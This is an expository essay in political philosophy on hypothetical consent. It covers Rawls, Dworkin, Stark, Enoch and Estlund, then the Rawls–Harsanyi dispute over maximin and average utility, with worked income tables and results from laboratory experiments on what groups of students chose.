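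Imagining such an agreement can still help people discover what they think. Someone who is sure that class should not determine a child's prospects may be unsure about inheritance tax. She can make some progress by asking which tax she would want if she did not know whether her parents owned anything.

A hypothetical agreement is also a useful check on bias. A landlord who sincerely believes that rent controls are unjust can ask whether he would still oppose them if he didn't know whether he would own ten houses or rent a room in one. He may find that some of his arguments appeal only to landlords. The check is imperfect because he has to do the imagining himself, and Rawls admits that our own inclinations will probably influence us when we try to reason as the parties would.

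A further benefit is publicity, because citizens who regard principles as the terms of an agreement expect everyone to know them and can use them to criticise what officials do. Dworkin thinks this helps explain why reflective equilibrium allows people to give up a conviction that does not fit their principles. Rawls compares the method to science, but Dworkin points out that a scientist who dismisses a pool of water in the desert as a mirage has to explain the illusion with the laws of optics, while someone who drops an awkward moral conviction offers no such explanation.

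Dworkin thinks she is more like a judge deciding whether there is a legal right to privacy. The judge looks for a principle that justifies most of the earlier decisions and can guide later ones, because it would be unfair to use power over people without a consistent public standard. This gives officials a good reason to set aside a conviction they cannot fit into any general principle, but a much weaker reason to think the conviction is false. Dworkin accepts that a society with different convictions might arrive at different principles.

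Scanlon thinks we can do without the veil. He would ask directly which principles people could justify to one another, and he argues that self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from this question. Rawls says that if people knew everything about themselves, they would agree unanimously only about a few obvious cases. The veil has the advantage of giving definite answers in more cases, but a method can also do this by leaving out something important, so we need to compare its answers with our other judgments.

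Dworkin's own later theory relies on an imagined choice. Clayton (2015) explains in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin uses a hypothetical insurance scheme to decide how to compensate people for disability, ill health or a lack of marketable skills. Roughly, he asks how much insurance people would have bought against these misfortunes if they had started with equal resources. This is consistent with his criticism of Rawls as long as the scheme is used to work out what compensation is fair, and not to argue that people must pay for a policy because they would have bought it.

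### A contract with one party

Ada and Ben could bargain over their grain because each knew what he or she could produce alone. If neither knew which one was Ada, they would have nothing to bargain about, and either could work out the best division without the other. Rawls's parties are in this position. To make their discussion more vivid, Rawls imagines a referee who relays their proposals and forbids them to form coalitions, but he then remarks that the parties do not need a referee because they will all reason alike.

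Dworkin notices that in these circumstances it does not matter whether each party has a veto, or even whether there is more than one party. Hampton (1980) goes further in *Contracts and Choices*, arguing that Rawls's parties do not make a contract when they settle on the two principles, and should not make one. In her view, Rawls uses the language of contract but selects his principles by another procedure.

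One reason Rawls gives for talking about agreement is that people who make an agreement must be able to keep it, so the parties must avoid terms that some of them might find unbearable. A man may bet his own savings on a horse, but he should not promise to pay a debt he could not meet if the horse lost. This restriction matters, but it does not require a second party. We could impose it on someone choosing alone by telling her that her choice is final and that she must be able to live with it whoever she turns out to be.

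Hampton's point is therefore about more than terminology. In an ordinary contract, a person who would do badly under the terms can refuse them. But a single chooser behind the veil might accept a small chance of a miserable life in return for a large chance of a very good one, and no one would then be refusing on behalf of the people who ended up miserable. Dworkin thought this veto made a contract unsuitable for utilitarians, but the veil seems to remove most of the veto's force. Rawls instead has to show that the chooser would refuse the gamble.

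### Stark's defence of hypothetical consent

So many philosophers accept that hypothetical consent cannot create obligations that Stark calls this claim the "standard indictment". She does not dispute it, but she thinks it doesn't undermine most contract theories.

Her reply is simplest for theories about morality. The indictment is that hypothetical consent falls short of actual consent, but the duty not to hurt people for fun does not depend on actual consent either. Scanlon explains why cruelty is wrong without claiming that cruel people once promised to be kind, so it is no objection to his theory that they did not.

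A critic might raise the deeper question of how an agreement among imaginary people could make anything wrong. Stark answers that we can ask a similar question about every supposed source of moral duties, including human nature, reason, and actual promises. This shows that contract theories are not alone in facing the problem, but they may still be wrong. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong simply because it hurts will not see why the agreement is needed.

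Stark also distinguishes between having a reason to do something and being open to force if one refuses. Suppose a woman promises a man $25 to weed her garden. Once he has done it, he has a right to the money and may enforce that right. If he instead weeds the garden without asking, he has no such right, even if she would have agreed to pay. A moral theory based on hypothetical agreement can avoid this problem because it does not have to justify force.

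A political theory has to account for coercion, because states force people to pay. Stark criticises the American philosopher Thomas Nagel for adapting Scanlon's moral theory to politics as if coercion made little difference. Nagel replaces Scanlon's "unforced" agreement with enforced conformity.

### Does this rescue the political contract?

Stark's solution is to give hypothetical consent a smaller role in politics. It can show that a principle or institution is legitimate, by which she means justified, but not that anyone must obey.

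Pitkin argued that a legitimate authority is, by definition, one that people subject to it must obey. Stark replies that the words "subject to" already contain the duty. Someone might recognise the Pope's authority as legitimate and still choose not to subject herself to it. The example shows that recognising an authority as legitimate does not make a person subject to it, but it fits a church better than a state, because nobody can opt out of a state's authority to tax.

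Some critics think that hypothetical consent cannot even justify principles, because ideal people would choose only principles that were already just. Stark answers that on Rawls's view the principles are just *because* ideal people would choose them. In a society whose members disagree about religion and morality, principles must be justifiable to everyone without relying on a disputed doctrine. She thinks every actual person has reason to adopt a principle if fully rational people who understood human needs and lacked only irrelevant information would choose it.

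The business owner will dispute that last step, because she knows things that the ideal choosers did not. Stark has to say that those facts are irrelevant to justice. That may well be true, but it is a moral claim we have to defend before we can trust the choice. So the choice can be essential to the argument for a principle, as Stark says, without being enough to justify it.

Stark says Rawls's further argument for obedience rests on a *natural duty of justice*, which requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. Rawls uses "obligation" only for duties that people take on voluntarily, and he denies that citizens in general have political obligations in this sense. He argues that the parties in the original position would choose the natural duty. Stark points out that this makes the duty a moral principle, and that hypothetical consent can justify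 a moral principle without having to bind people as a promise does.

This answers the objection that citizens never agreed, but the problem of force remains. Stark holds that the state may coerce people only if they have a duty to obey, and that contract theorists justify enforcement on grounds other than hypothetical consent. Yet in Rawls's theory, the duty to obey rests on hypothetical consent. If that duty is what allows the state to collect taxes by force, then hypothetical consent still helps justify the force, though less directly.

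That may be acceptable, since people may enforce some moral duties without anyone's consent. A passer-by can stop a man from beating his neighbour without asking whether he agreed to the rule against assault. The gardener's case is different because she wrongs nobody by leaving her garden full of weeds. But someone who refuses to help pay for courts and police may be wronging her neighbours, if Kant is right that people who live side by side owe one another a common system of law.

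This seems to be the best way to complete Stark's defence. But it relies on how badly people need courts and police, so it gives less support to forcing people to pay for museums. It also doesn't answer Simmons's objection about just institutions abroad, unless being born within a state's borders is enough to make its institutions apply to a person.

The defence also gives up much of what made consent attractive. Rawls says the members of a just society impose their obligations on themselves, and Nagel suggests that showing people they have good reason to accept their institutions is the nearest we can get to making those institutions voluntary. Stark finds some truth in this. She imagines a merchant who sells a product made in dangerous conditions. The merchant might sell it because a gang threatens her, because she would otherwise go out of business, or because she believes in free markets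 and sees nothing wrong with the sale. Citizens who accept the principles behind their laws are like the merchant who believes in what she is doing.

But having a reason to accept something is not the same as accepting it. A patient may have excellent reasons to have an operation, but if surgeons operate on her against her will, she has not had it voluntarily. Stark therefore thinks it is somewhat misleading to present hypothetical consent as closely related to voluntary agreement. She defends hypothetical consent as a way to justify political principles to people who never had a choice about living under them.

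## Two attempts to give hypothetical consent a force of its own

Stark defends hypothetical consent by claiming less for it. David Enoch and David Estlund try to show that it can sometimes take the place of actual consent. Enoch thinks it can do so in medicine but not in politics. Estlund thinks it can give people a duty to obey even when they have refused to accept one.

### The transitivity argument

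*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts from cases in which it seems natural to appeal to what people would have agreed to. Suppose a man is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and the only person nearby does not speak his language. She may hold him back, apparently because he would agree if he knew the bridge was unsafe. Yet consent is a power, and a power normally has an effect only when someone uses it, just as rain that could have fallen but didn't does nothing for a thirsty person.

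That is close to Dworkin's objection. Enoch also sets out a different one, which asks why the person would have agreed. Take a doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious patient:

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
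4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the patient's hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch calls this the *transitivity argument*, after the relation in the third step. It seems even stronger when applied to the state. Suppose a man rejects the state but, if he had been rational, would have accepted it for a reason, perhaps that life without a state is a war of all against all. If that is a good reason, it seems to justify the state directly, whatever he would have agreed to. His hypothetical consent could still be evidence that the state is justified. Similarly, a Christian can ask what Jesus would do to find out what is right, without thinking that an act is right *because* Jesus would do it.

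Enoch combines the two objections using Waldron's distinction between the will and reasons. Consent matters in a will-based theory because it shows that a person has used her will in the right way, and in a reason-based theory because it shows that she has the right sort of reasons. Hypothetical consent seems to fail in both:

- If the will is what matters, hypothetical consent shows only that she *would have* used her will, not that she did.
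- If reasons are what matter, the transitivity argument applies, and we can appeal to the reasons directly.

Enoch accepts the first four steps of the argument but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Suppose a plant absorbs a substance because the substance dissolves in water. The substance dissolves because of its physical structure, but several other structures would have made it dissolve equally well, and the plant would still have absorbed it. So the best explanation of the absorption is that the substance dissolves, even though its structure explains why it dissolves.

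In the same way, the patient might have wanted the transfusion because she loves life, because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she has work to finish. The doctor does not need to know which. If he cares that she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent has some force of its own.

This reply is less convincing for the man who would have accepted the state if he had been rational. To find out whether he would accept it, we have to ask what good reasons there are to accept the state, so we are already discussing those reasons. Enoch allows that the problem might not arise if being rational meant only choosing effective means to one's own ends.

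### Five patients

So far Enoch has shown only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it does, he compares five patients who need a transfusion to stay alive. Two are Christian Scientists, who in his example have a firm religious commitment to refusing blood. Two others are terrified of needles. In each pair, one patient is awake and refuses, and the other is unconscious but would have refused if awake. The fifth patient is unconscious and would gladly have agreed.

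Suppose the doctor thinks that the unconscious Christian Scientist's beliefs are false and that she would be better off alive. Enoch is confident that the doctor may treat the unconscious man who fears needles. He is not sure whether the doctor may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is sure that treating her is more troubling. The difference is surprisingly hard to explain, because both patients would have refused treatment. Asking what they would have said if they had been rational does not distinguish them either, since we can suppose that a rational person would not share his fear or her faith.

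Enoch thinks the woman's refusal runs deeper than the man's. The man probably wishes he were not afraid of needles and would like his love of life to outweigh the fear. The woman wants to refuse blood and wants to be someone who refuses it. Enoch takes this idea of desires about desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The woman's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, so giving her a transfusion violates something central to her. The man may see his fear as something that happens to him. Enoch calls the value at stake *nonalienation*, which roughly means living by commitments one regards as one's own.

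Someone could object that the woman's commitments alone now explain why the doctor should hold back, so what she would have consented to is irrelevant. Enoch replies that a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood because of a different doctrine would have the same claim on the doctor. The doctor holds back because the doctrine is hers, even though he thinks it is false. Enoch also imagines an unconscious believer who would have lost his nerve and asked for the blood. This man seems to differ both from a believer who would still have refused and from a patient with no objection. If so, his commitments and what he would have said both matter, though Enoch admits that the case is unclear.

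The first reply seems better than the second. It explains why a doctor should care about a patient's values even when he thinks they are mistaken, without implying that she has made a decision. But the doctor could learn her values from her diary or her sister, and he would lose little if he never imagined asking her a question. Enoch says he is tempted not to care whether we describe this as respecting her hypothetical consent or her deep commitments.

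### Who gets to decide?

In another of Enoch's examples, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists. If she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy because it is his dinner and he should have the last word, even though salt is not central to who he is. Enoch calls this second value *sovereignty*. Hypothetical consent cannot satisfy it, because if the decision is his and he has made it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other conditions.

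The two values together explain his verdicts about the patients:

| Patient | Does treatment override a decision? | Does it conflict with deep commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| **Christian Scientist, awake** | Yes | Yes |
| **Afraid of needles, awake** | Yes | No |
| **Christian Scientist, unconscious** | No | Yes |
| **Afraid of needles, unconscious** | No | No |
| **Would have agreed, unconscious** | No | No |

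Citizens can say for themselves whether they consent. Enoch thinks that sovereignty and fit with people's deep commitments both matter in politics, but that sovereignty matters especially because politics is partly about who gets to decide. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on someone who actually disagrees with it and then claim that her liberty is intact because her deeper commitments support it. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a regime, but a dictatorship that did so would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

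Suppose Greta and Owen both reject the state and refuse to pay their taxes. Owen hates parting with money, but he is ashamed of this and on reflection thinks everyone should contribute. Like the man who fears needles, he could give in without acting against his deepest values. But he is awake and has said no, so taxing him still overrides his decision. Greta has believed all her life that nobody has a right to command anyone else. Under conditions that brought out her deepest commitments, she would refuse even more firmly. The state could say she would agree if she were rational, but then it would be appealing to reasons she does not accept, and it might as well argue for those reasons directly.

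So Enoch's version of hypothetical consent gives the state no justification to offer its most principled opponents. It can also justify too much to people who have learned to accept a bad position. The villagers in the discussion of Kant revered their hereditary lords, so a lord who ruled them as they wished would not alienate them from their values. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) returns to nonalienation and sovereignty to explain how consent can be extremely important and yet often suspicious. The article also discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the limited options they have.

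Enoch's case against hypothetical consent in politics is convincing, but it leaves open what sovereignty requires in political cases. He can have the last word about his own salt because the dinner is his. Greta and Owen share a tax system and might disagree about it, so they cannot both have the last word, though each can have a vote. If an equal vote is enough for sovereignty, a state could respect theirs without the consent of either. Otherwise, Simmons is probably right that hardly any state has authority over most of its citizens. Enoch objects that the people have no say under the dictatorship, which suggests that a fair share in the decision might be enough.

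### Can a refusal be void?

Estlund asks what people would agree to if they acted as they morally should, whatever their own values are. Estlund (2005), *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, defines *authority* as the moral power to require someone to do something by telling them to do it. Estlund accepts that consent can give one person authority over another, but he holds that authority can sometimes exist without it.

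Estlund imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" and he refuses. Estlund expects us to agree that this is wrong of him. But if authority always requires consent, Joe has escaped hers by behaving badly, or as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund thinks instead that Joe's wrongful refusal is void, so he has to obey her just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*.

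Estlund thinks Joe should not only help the injured but also obey the attendant when her orders are slightly wrong. In his example, she tells Joe to fetch bandages from what is left of an overhead compartment, and Joe correctly believes that it would be wiser to look for fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages, unless the stakes are very high, because the attendant is in charge. Authority differs from good leadership in that it includes a duty to obey even some mistaken orders.

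Estlund supports the idea of a void refusal by comparing it with void consent. If a man signs away his house at gunpoint, or because the buyer has deceived him, his signature does not count. So consent must meet certain standards to have any effect. Estlund asks why consent theorists apply no standards to refusal.

An obvious answer is that force and fraud prevent consent from expressing what a person really wants, whereas Joe's refusal expresses exactly what he wants. Estlund admits that his comparison won't persuade someone who thinks only defects of this kind can make consent void. But such a person would have to accept that a man who knowingly and freely agreed to be a slave really would be one. Most major consent theorists thought there are some rights nobody can give away, even willingly. They therefore treat some consent as void for reasons unrelated to what the person wants, and Estlund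 thinks they should explain why they never treat a refusal the same way.

There does seem to be an explanation. In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank reports Daniel Koltonski's argument that consent changes people's rights and duties, while refusal usually leaves them as they were. If we cancel the signature the man gave at gunpoint, we return to the situation before he signed. If we cancel Joe's refusal, we return to the situation before he answered, when he had not agreed to anything. To put Joe under the attendant's authority, we have to cancel his refusal *and* put an agreement in its place. Estlund says that this is what he means by a void refusal, but the comparison with force and fraud does not show that any refusals are void in this sense.

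Normative consent would be very useful to a consent theorist if it worked. Tacit consent does not solve what Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, calls the "problem of massive nonconsent", but Estlund's theory could apply even to people nobody has asked. Suppose Jodi would have been wrong to refuse a certain authority, but nobody gave her the chance to accept or refuse it. If someone had asked her, she would have been under the authority whatever she answered. Estlund argues that the question would therefore have given her no real choice, so she missed nothing by not being asked. That seems right if he is right about Joe.

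### Touching, cars and stereos

Many wrongful refusals are still effective. Estlund supposes that a husband and wife have promised to be sexually available to each other to some degree, so that it might be wrong for one of them to refuse too often. Even then, each refusal makes it wrong for the other to go ahead. Similarly, if a friend has lent you her car several times and wants to borrow yours to go to the cinema, it may be wrong to refuse if you don't need it, but it would still be wrong for her to take it after you refused.

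Estlund thinks that other wrongful refusals are void. If your roommate objects every time you want to play your stereo, he eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits he does not know exactly what distinguishes such cases from the refusal of sex or of the car, but he suggests that treating the latter refusals as void would allow one person to interfere with another's body or property. Authority only gives the other person a duty to obey and does not allow anyone to do anything.

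Estlund (2011), *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, gives a similar answer. Edmundson imagines a rich man who wrongly refuses to give $5 to a destitute man who desperately needs food. If wrongful refusals can be void, it might seem that the poor man already owns the $5. Estlund agrees that this would be implausible, because ownership would entitle the poor man to do things to the rich man, such as physically stopping him from taking the money back. But he denies that his view has this result, because "normative consent permits nothing".

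That makes the theory safer but much less useful to a state, which also has to justify collecting taxes by force. Even if Owen has a duty to pay, normative consent does not allow anyone to force him to pay.

Estlund also needs to explain why a refusal that protects a person from interference should be harder to void than one that protects her from a duty. On his theory, a person can forbid someone to touch her shoulder even when it is wrong of her to refuse, but she cannot avoid a duty to give up a third of her income every year by wrongly refusing to accept it. The size of the burden cannot explain the difference, because the duty to pay is a much greater burden than a hand on the shoulder.

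### Does the duty to consent do any work?

Joe's refusal is wrong because people are injured, he can help them, and the attendant knows what to do. Critics ask why those facts don't give her authority directly, rather than through what Joe should have agreed to. According to Frank, Gopal Sreenivasan calls normative consent "otiose" (serving no purpose), and Edmundson says that it explains nothing. This is much the same complaint as the transitivity argument. Enoch thinks Estlund is especially vulnerable to it because Estlund's imagined conditions are moral ones. We have to know what Joe ought to do before we can say what he would agree to.

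In his 2005 article, Estlund replies that whether Joe ought to accept a *new* authority is a different question from whether he is already under one. Suppose a driver asks a passenger to do as he says, within reason, about looking after the car. Refusing might be so rude that it would be wrong, even if the driver has had no authority over her until now. Estlund also rejects the idea behind the third step of the transitivity argument. He says that certain facts may be a sufficient basis for a duty to consent, and that duty a sufficient basis for authority, without the facts alone being a sufficient basis for authority.

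Estlund thinks that normative consent, unlike its rivals, also explains why only some valuable projects give a person authority over others. Suppose a woman's religion is true, and a temple to her god would be enormously valuable. She still has no authority to make strangers build it. But someone who is well placed to organise the rescue of a drowning swimmer may have authority over the people on the beach. Estlund's explanation is that it would be wrong to refuse the rescuer's authority but not the temple builder's.

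This only moves the question back a step, to why it is wrong to refuse the rescuer. Presumably it is wrong because people must help to save a life when they can do so with little sacrifice, but have no duty to build temples. That duty to help seems to explain directly why they should do what the rescuer says. Joe also has a good, direct reason to fetch the bandages when the attendant orders him to, even if she is slightly wrong, because the rescue would go more slowly if every passenger acted on his own opinion about what to do first.

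Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, argues that emergencies do not even show that people have a duty to consent. They have a duty to get the urgent task done, which may mean following a leader, but there are good reasons not to accept her authority. Even if they had to accept it, they would have reason to obey only orders relevant to the task. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, also starts with someone who takes charge in a crisis and gives the right orders. He argues against normative consent and all other theories on which she gains authority without the others having to do anything.

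Estlund's strongest reply would be a case in which people ought to promise to obey but do not already have a duty to obey, and Frank argues that there cannot be one. If a person already has a duty to do exactly what he would be promising, the promise is unnecessary, just as nobody needs to promise not to murder his neighbour. If his duty is less specific, he can choose how to fulfil it. Suppose neighbours have agreed that each will lend the others one tool a month, of the owner's choice. None of them has agreed to lend his hedge trimmer in particular. Similarly, citizens with a general duty to support their state might fulfil it by promising money, and would not have to promise to obey every law.

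In his later reply to critics, Estlund does give a reason to promise obedience in particular. People break the law more often than they would if they believed they had a duty to obey it. He calls this shortfall the *compliance gap* and illustrates it with an official estimate that the United States lost $353 billion to tax evasion in 2001. Some of that evasion has nothing to do with what people think they owe the state, but he guesses that much lawbreaking is by people who think it is morally justified. They could hardly think so if they had promised to obey. Public promises would also assure citizens that others would comply. So Estlund concludes that citizens of a democracy that makes reasonably good decisions would be wrong to refuse to promise if they had the chance.

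This is a better argument than the plane crash, because a promise might do some good that obedience alone would not. But a promise can reassure people only if someone actually makes it. Suppose Ruth ought to have promised on Monday to visit her lonely uncle on Sunday, so that he could look forward to it all week. She did not promise, and he is not expecting her. She has been unkind, and she may still have good reasons to go, but if she stays at home she is not breaking her word or letting down someone who expects her. Likewise, even if Greta should have promised to obey the law, it does not follow that she now has the duty the promise would have created.

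Estlund's theory is still more plausible than the view that people consent to any government they live under, because it allows them to refuse a tyrant. But Greta thinks she is right to refuse a democracy as well. To show that her refusal is void, Estlund first has to convince her that it is wrong. He would need to explain why people should support a democratic state, whether or not they would have consented to it.

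## Would people who did not know their own position choose Rawls's principles?

A hypothetical agreement can guide us only if we can work out what people would agree to. Rawls thought that people who did not know their own position would choose his two principles. The economist John Harsanyi used much the same idea in the 1950s, before Rawls published his version, and concluded that such people would choose whatever gave the highest average well-being.

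Suppose Dana must choose one of three societies to live in without knowing whether she will end up in the top, middle or bottom third. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of pounds, and all three societies have the same liberties and opportunities.

| | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Society A** | 100 | 60 | 10 | 56.7 |
| **Society B** | 60 | 50 | 30 | 46.7 |
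| **Society C** | 85 | 55 | 25 | 55 |

*Maximin*, short for "the maximum of the minimums", is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. If Dana followed it, she would choose B, where the bottom third gets 30. She would also choose B under Rawls's difference principle. If she wanted the highest average, she would choose A. If she wanted the highest average among societies where nobody gets less than 20, she would choose C, because some people in A get less than that.

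### Why Rawls recommends caution

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor rule, since it means choosing as if an enemy would decide your place. He thinks it makes sense when people have no real basis for estimating probabilities, when they can secure a minimum good enough that they care little about having more, and when the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. He believes the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions.

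Dana knows more than Rawls's parties, who do not know how many people are at the bottom or even what all the possible outcomes are. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor part in his argument. So he might still advise her to be cautious. If she could live well on 30 and would be desperate on 10, the chance of 100 may not be worth the risk.

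The argument is most convincing when it concerns liberty. Suppose one of the principles would allow a majority to ban minority religions whenever this raised average happiness. A person behind the veil might turn out to be a devout member of such a religion, and Rawls thinks that anyone willing to gamble with her freedom of conscience does not take her convictions seriously. The parties also choose only once, so they could not recover from a bad choice the way a gambler can often win back lost money.

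Rawls also asks the parties to consider the *strains of commitment*, or how hard it would be to keep the agreement if things turned out badly for them. They must be able to follow its principles willingly. In a utilitarian society, people at the bottom might have to accept worse prospects all their lives so that people who are already better off can gain more. Rawls doubts that many could do this without resentment. He also thinks their self-respect would suffer, because everybody would know why their prospects were worse.

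People at the top can feel strains too. Harsanyi points out that someone who missed out on a life-saving drug or a university education could complain about an ancestor who voted to give the worst off so much priority. Still, accepting 60 when one might have had 100 is surely easier than accepting 10 when one might have had 30.

Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle behind the veil even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls says the slaves cannot object that nobody ever faced that risk, because his own theory also relies on an agreement that nobody made. They have to show that people behind the veil would reject the principle. Many readers will think the slaves can answer more simply that slavery is wrong, whatever risks anyone would have accepted.

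Caution is a much stronger reason to reject A than to reject C. If 25 is enough to live on decently, Dana could accept every outcome in C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls admitted that theories combining equal liberty with this kind of guaranteed minimum, which he called *mixed conceptions*, were much harder to argue against than utilitarianism. He later said that maximin alone could not justify the difference principle.

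Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity to argue against C. Moving from B to C gives the top third another £25,000 a year and the middle third another £5,000, but takes £5,000 from the bottom third. Under the difference principle, the better off may not gain at the expense of the worst off. Rawls thought that people at the bottom of a society like C would feel left behind and withdraw from politics, and that citizens would never stop arguing about how high the minimum should be. He may be right, but his parties care only about how they themselves will fare, so they would reject C for this reason only if the resentment were bad enough to outweigh an average gain of more than £8,000 a year.

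### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is dull, badly paid and close to home. The other is excellent, but she would have to fly to Chicago to take it. Because her plane might crash, maximin requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, she should never cross a street.

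Harsanyi thinks that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of n people, each then has a 1/n chance of occupying each position. If u₁ is the well-being, or *utility*, of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on, her expected utility is:

u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n

This is also the society's average utility, so a person who wants to do as well as she can will choose the society with the highest average.

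Rawls accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption of equal chances. He thinks that parties who know nothing about the probabilities have no grounds for treating them as equal, and could not justify to their descendants a gamble that relied on doing so. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose freely between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you bet on a win, you are treating its probability as at least one half, whether or not you have thought about it.

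Harsanyi argues that following maximin likewise amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain. The three societies roughly illustrate this. Suppose Dana cares only about her expected income and thinks she is as likely to be in the middle as at the top. She would prefer B to both A and C only if she thought her chance of being at the bottom was above 75%, but it is one in three. Rawls could answer that she should not care only about her expected income, because losing £15,000 matters much more to someone with £25,000 than to someone with £100,000.

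Harsanyi also thinks the difference principle has unacceptable results. In his example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia but only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says the principle would give it to the cancer patient, because he is worse off. Rawls replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that the principle is not meant for small-scale decisions like this one. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept", because governments face the same choice when they divide medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients.

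Rawls could have given a better reply. The difference principle covers income, wealth and positions of power, and its least advantaged group is roughly the unskilled workers, not the sickest people. The example therefore does not refute the principle, but it does show that maximin would be a bad rule for people behind the veil to use for everything, since someone who might turn out to be either patient would surely want the drug to go to the one it could cure.

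A related objection is that the difference principle would forbid a change that gave the better off a billion dollars if it cost the worst off a penny. Rawls answers that such choices do not arise in a society with equal liberties and open careers, because up to a point the gains of the better off also help those at the bottom. His answer is a claim about economics, and the case for the principle is weaker if that claim is false.

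### Income, utility and risk

Harsanyi measures utility by the risks that people would take to get what they want, so he would not simply compare average incomes. If a woman will pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 is worth at least a thousand times as much to her as $5.

For most people, though, each extra pound matters less as they get richer. Suppose utility is the square root of income, so income has to quadruple for utility to double.

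| | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Society A** | 56.7 | 6.97 |
| **Society B** | 46.7 | 6.76 |
| **Society C** | 55 | 7.21 |

Harsanyi's chooser would now prefer C. If extra money lost its value much faster than this, she would prefer B. So she can be very cautious about money. She is neutral only about risks to her utility, which already reflects how much she would mind being poor.

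Rawls objects that this makes justice depend partly on people's taste for gambling. Harsanyi replies that the risks people take show how badly they want things, so a student who would risk a great deal to go to university must want it very much. That seems right about the student, but a man who risks his savings at roulette may simply enjoy the game, and Harsanyi's measure does not distinguish him from someone who desperately needs the money.

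Rawls's parties compare societies by primary goods, such as liberties and income, rather than by how satisfied people are. Harsanyi asks the chooser to imagine being each member of society in turn, with that person's tastes and history. He thinks we make such comparisons all the time. For example, to judge whether it is fair to give students in a dormitory a lot of fish, we have to ask whether *they* like fish. Rawls accepts that we can imagine being in someone else's situation, but he thinks average satisfaction is meaningless when each figure is based on a different person's preferences, because the chooser has no aims of her own by which to compare a monk's life with a gambler's.

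The two men are often said to disagree about how much risk a rational person would take. Rawls denies that his parties are timid by nature, since they do not know whether they like risk. He thinks even a gambler should be cautious behind the veil, because she might be born into a society that would not let her gamble. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that arguments of this kind support only insurance against disaster. In a passage quoted in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992), he says that we insure our houses because losing everything would be a calamity, and that this is different from making the worst outcome as good as possible. Reasoning this way, Dana would choose C, where the bottom third is a little worse off than in B and everyone else is better off.

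Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is really about moral ideals. He holds that Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Harsanyi similarly suggests that equal chances can stand for the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight. If Moehler is right, we cannot settle the dispute by asking what a rational person would choose, because Harsanyi and Rawls have each built their own view of how to treat people into the choice.

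### What groups of students chose

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested Rawls's prediction on real people in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's later book covers 98 experimental sessions at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

Each session had five students. They read about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. In the basic version, they passed a test on the principles and then practised by choosing one and drawing a slip that gave them a place in society and a small payment. They then discussed which principle to adopt as a group and voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted their principle and gave each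 student a random place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and about three-quarters chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum. That minimum averaged between $10,000 and $11,500 a year at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Agreement was surprisingly easy. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 succeeded, and the seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes.

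In the discussions, many students said that nobody should starve, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to get rich. Dana would be following these students' principle if she chose C. Later experiments by other researchers have also generally found little support for the difference principle.

These results count against the claim that people behind a veil would naturally choose the difference principle, but they do not test Rawls's argument for it very well. On one practice slip, a student in the lowest class earned $1.30 under the highest minimum and 60 cents under the highest average, and nobody finds it unbearable to lose 70 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to raise the stakes, for example by giving some groups a $40 credit that their choice would reduce, but they accepted that this was nothing like choosing a lifetime's income. The students also knew their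 own talents and ambitions, and one of them expected to be making "a hell of a lot of money" after fifty.

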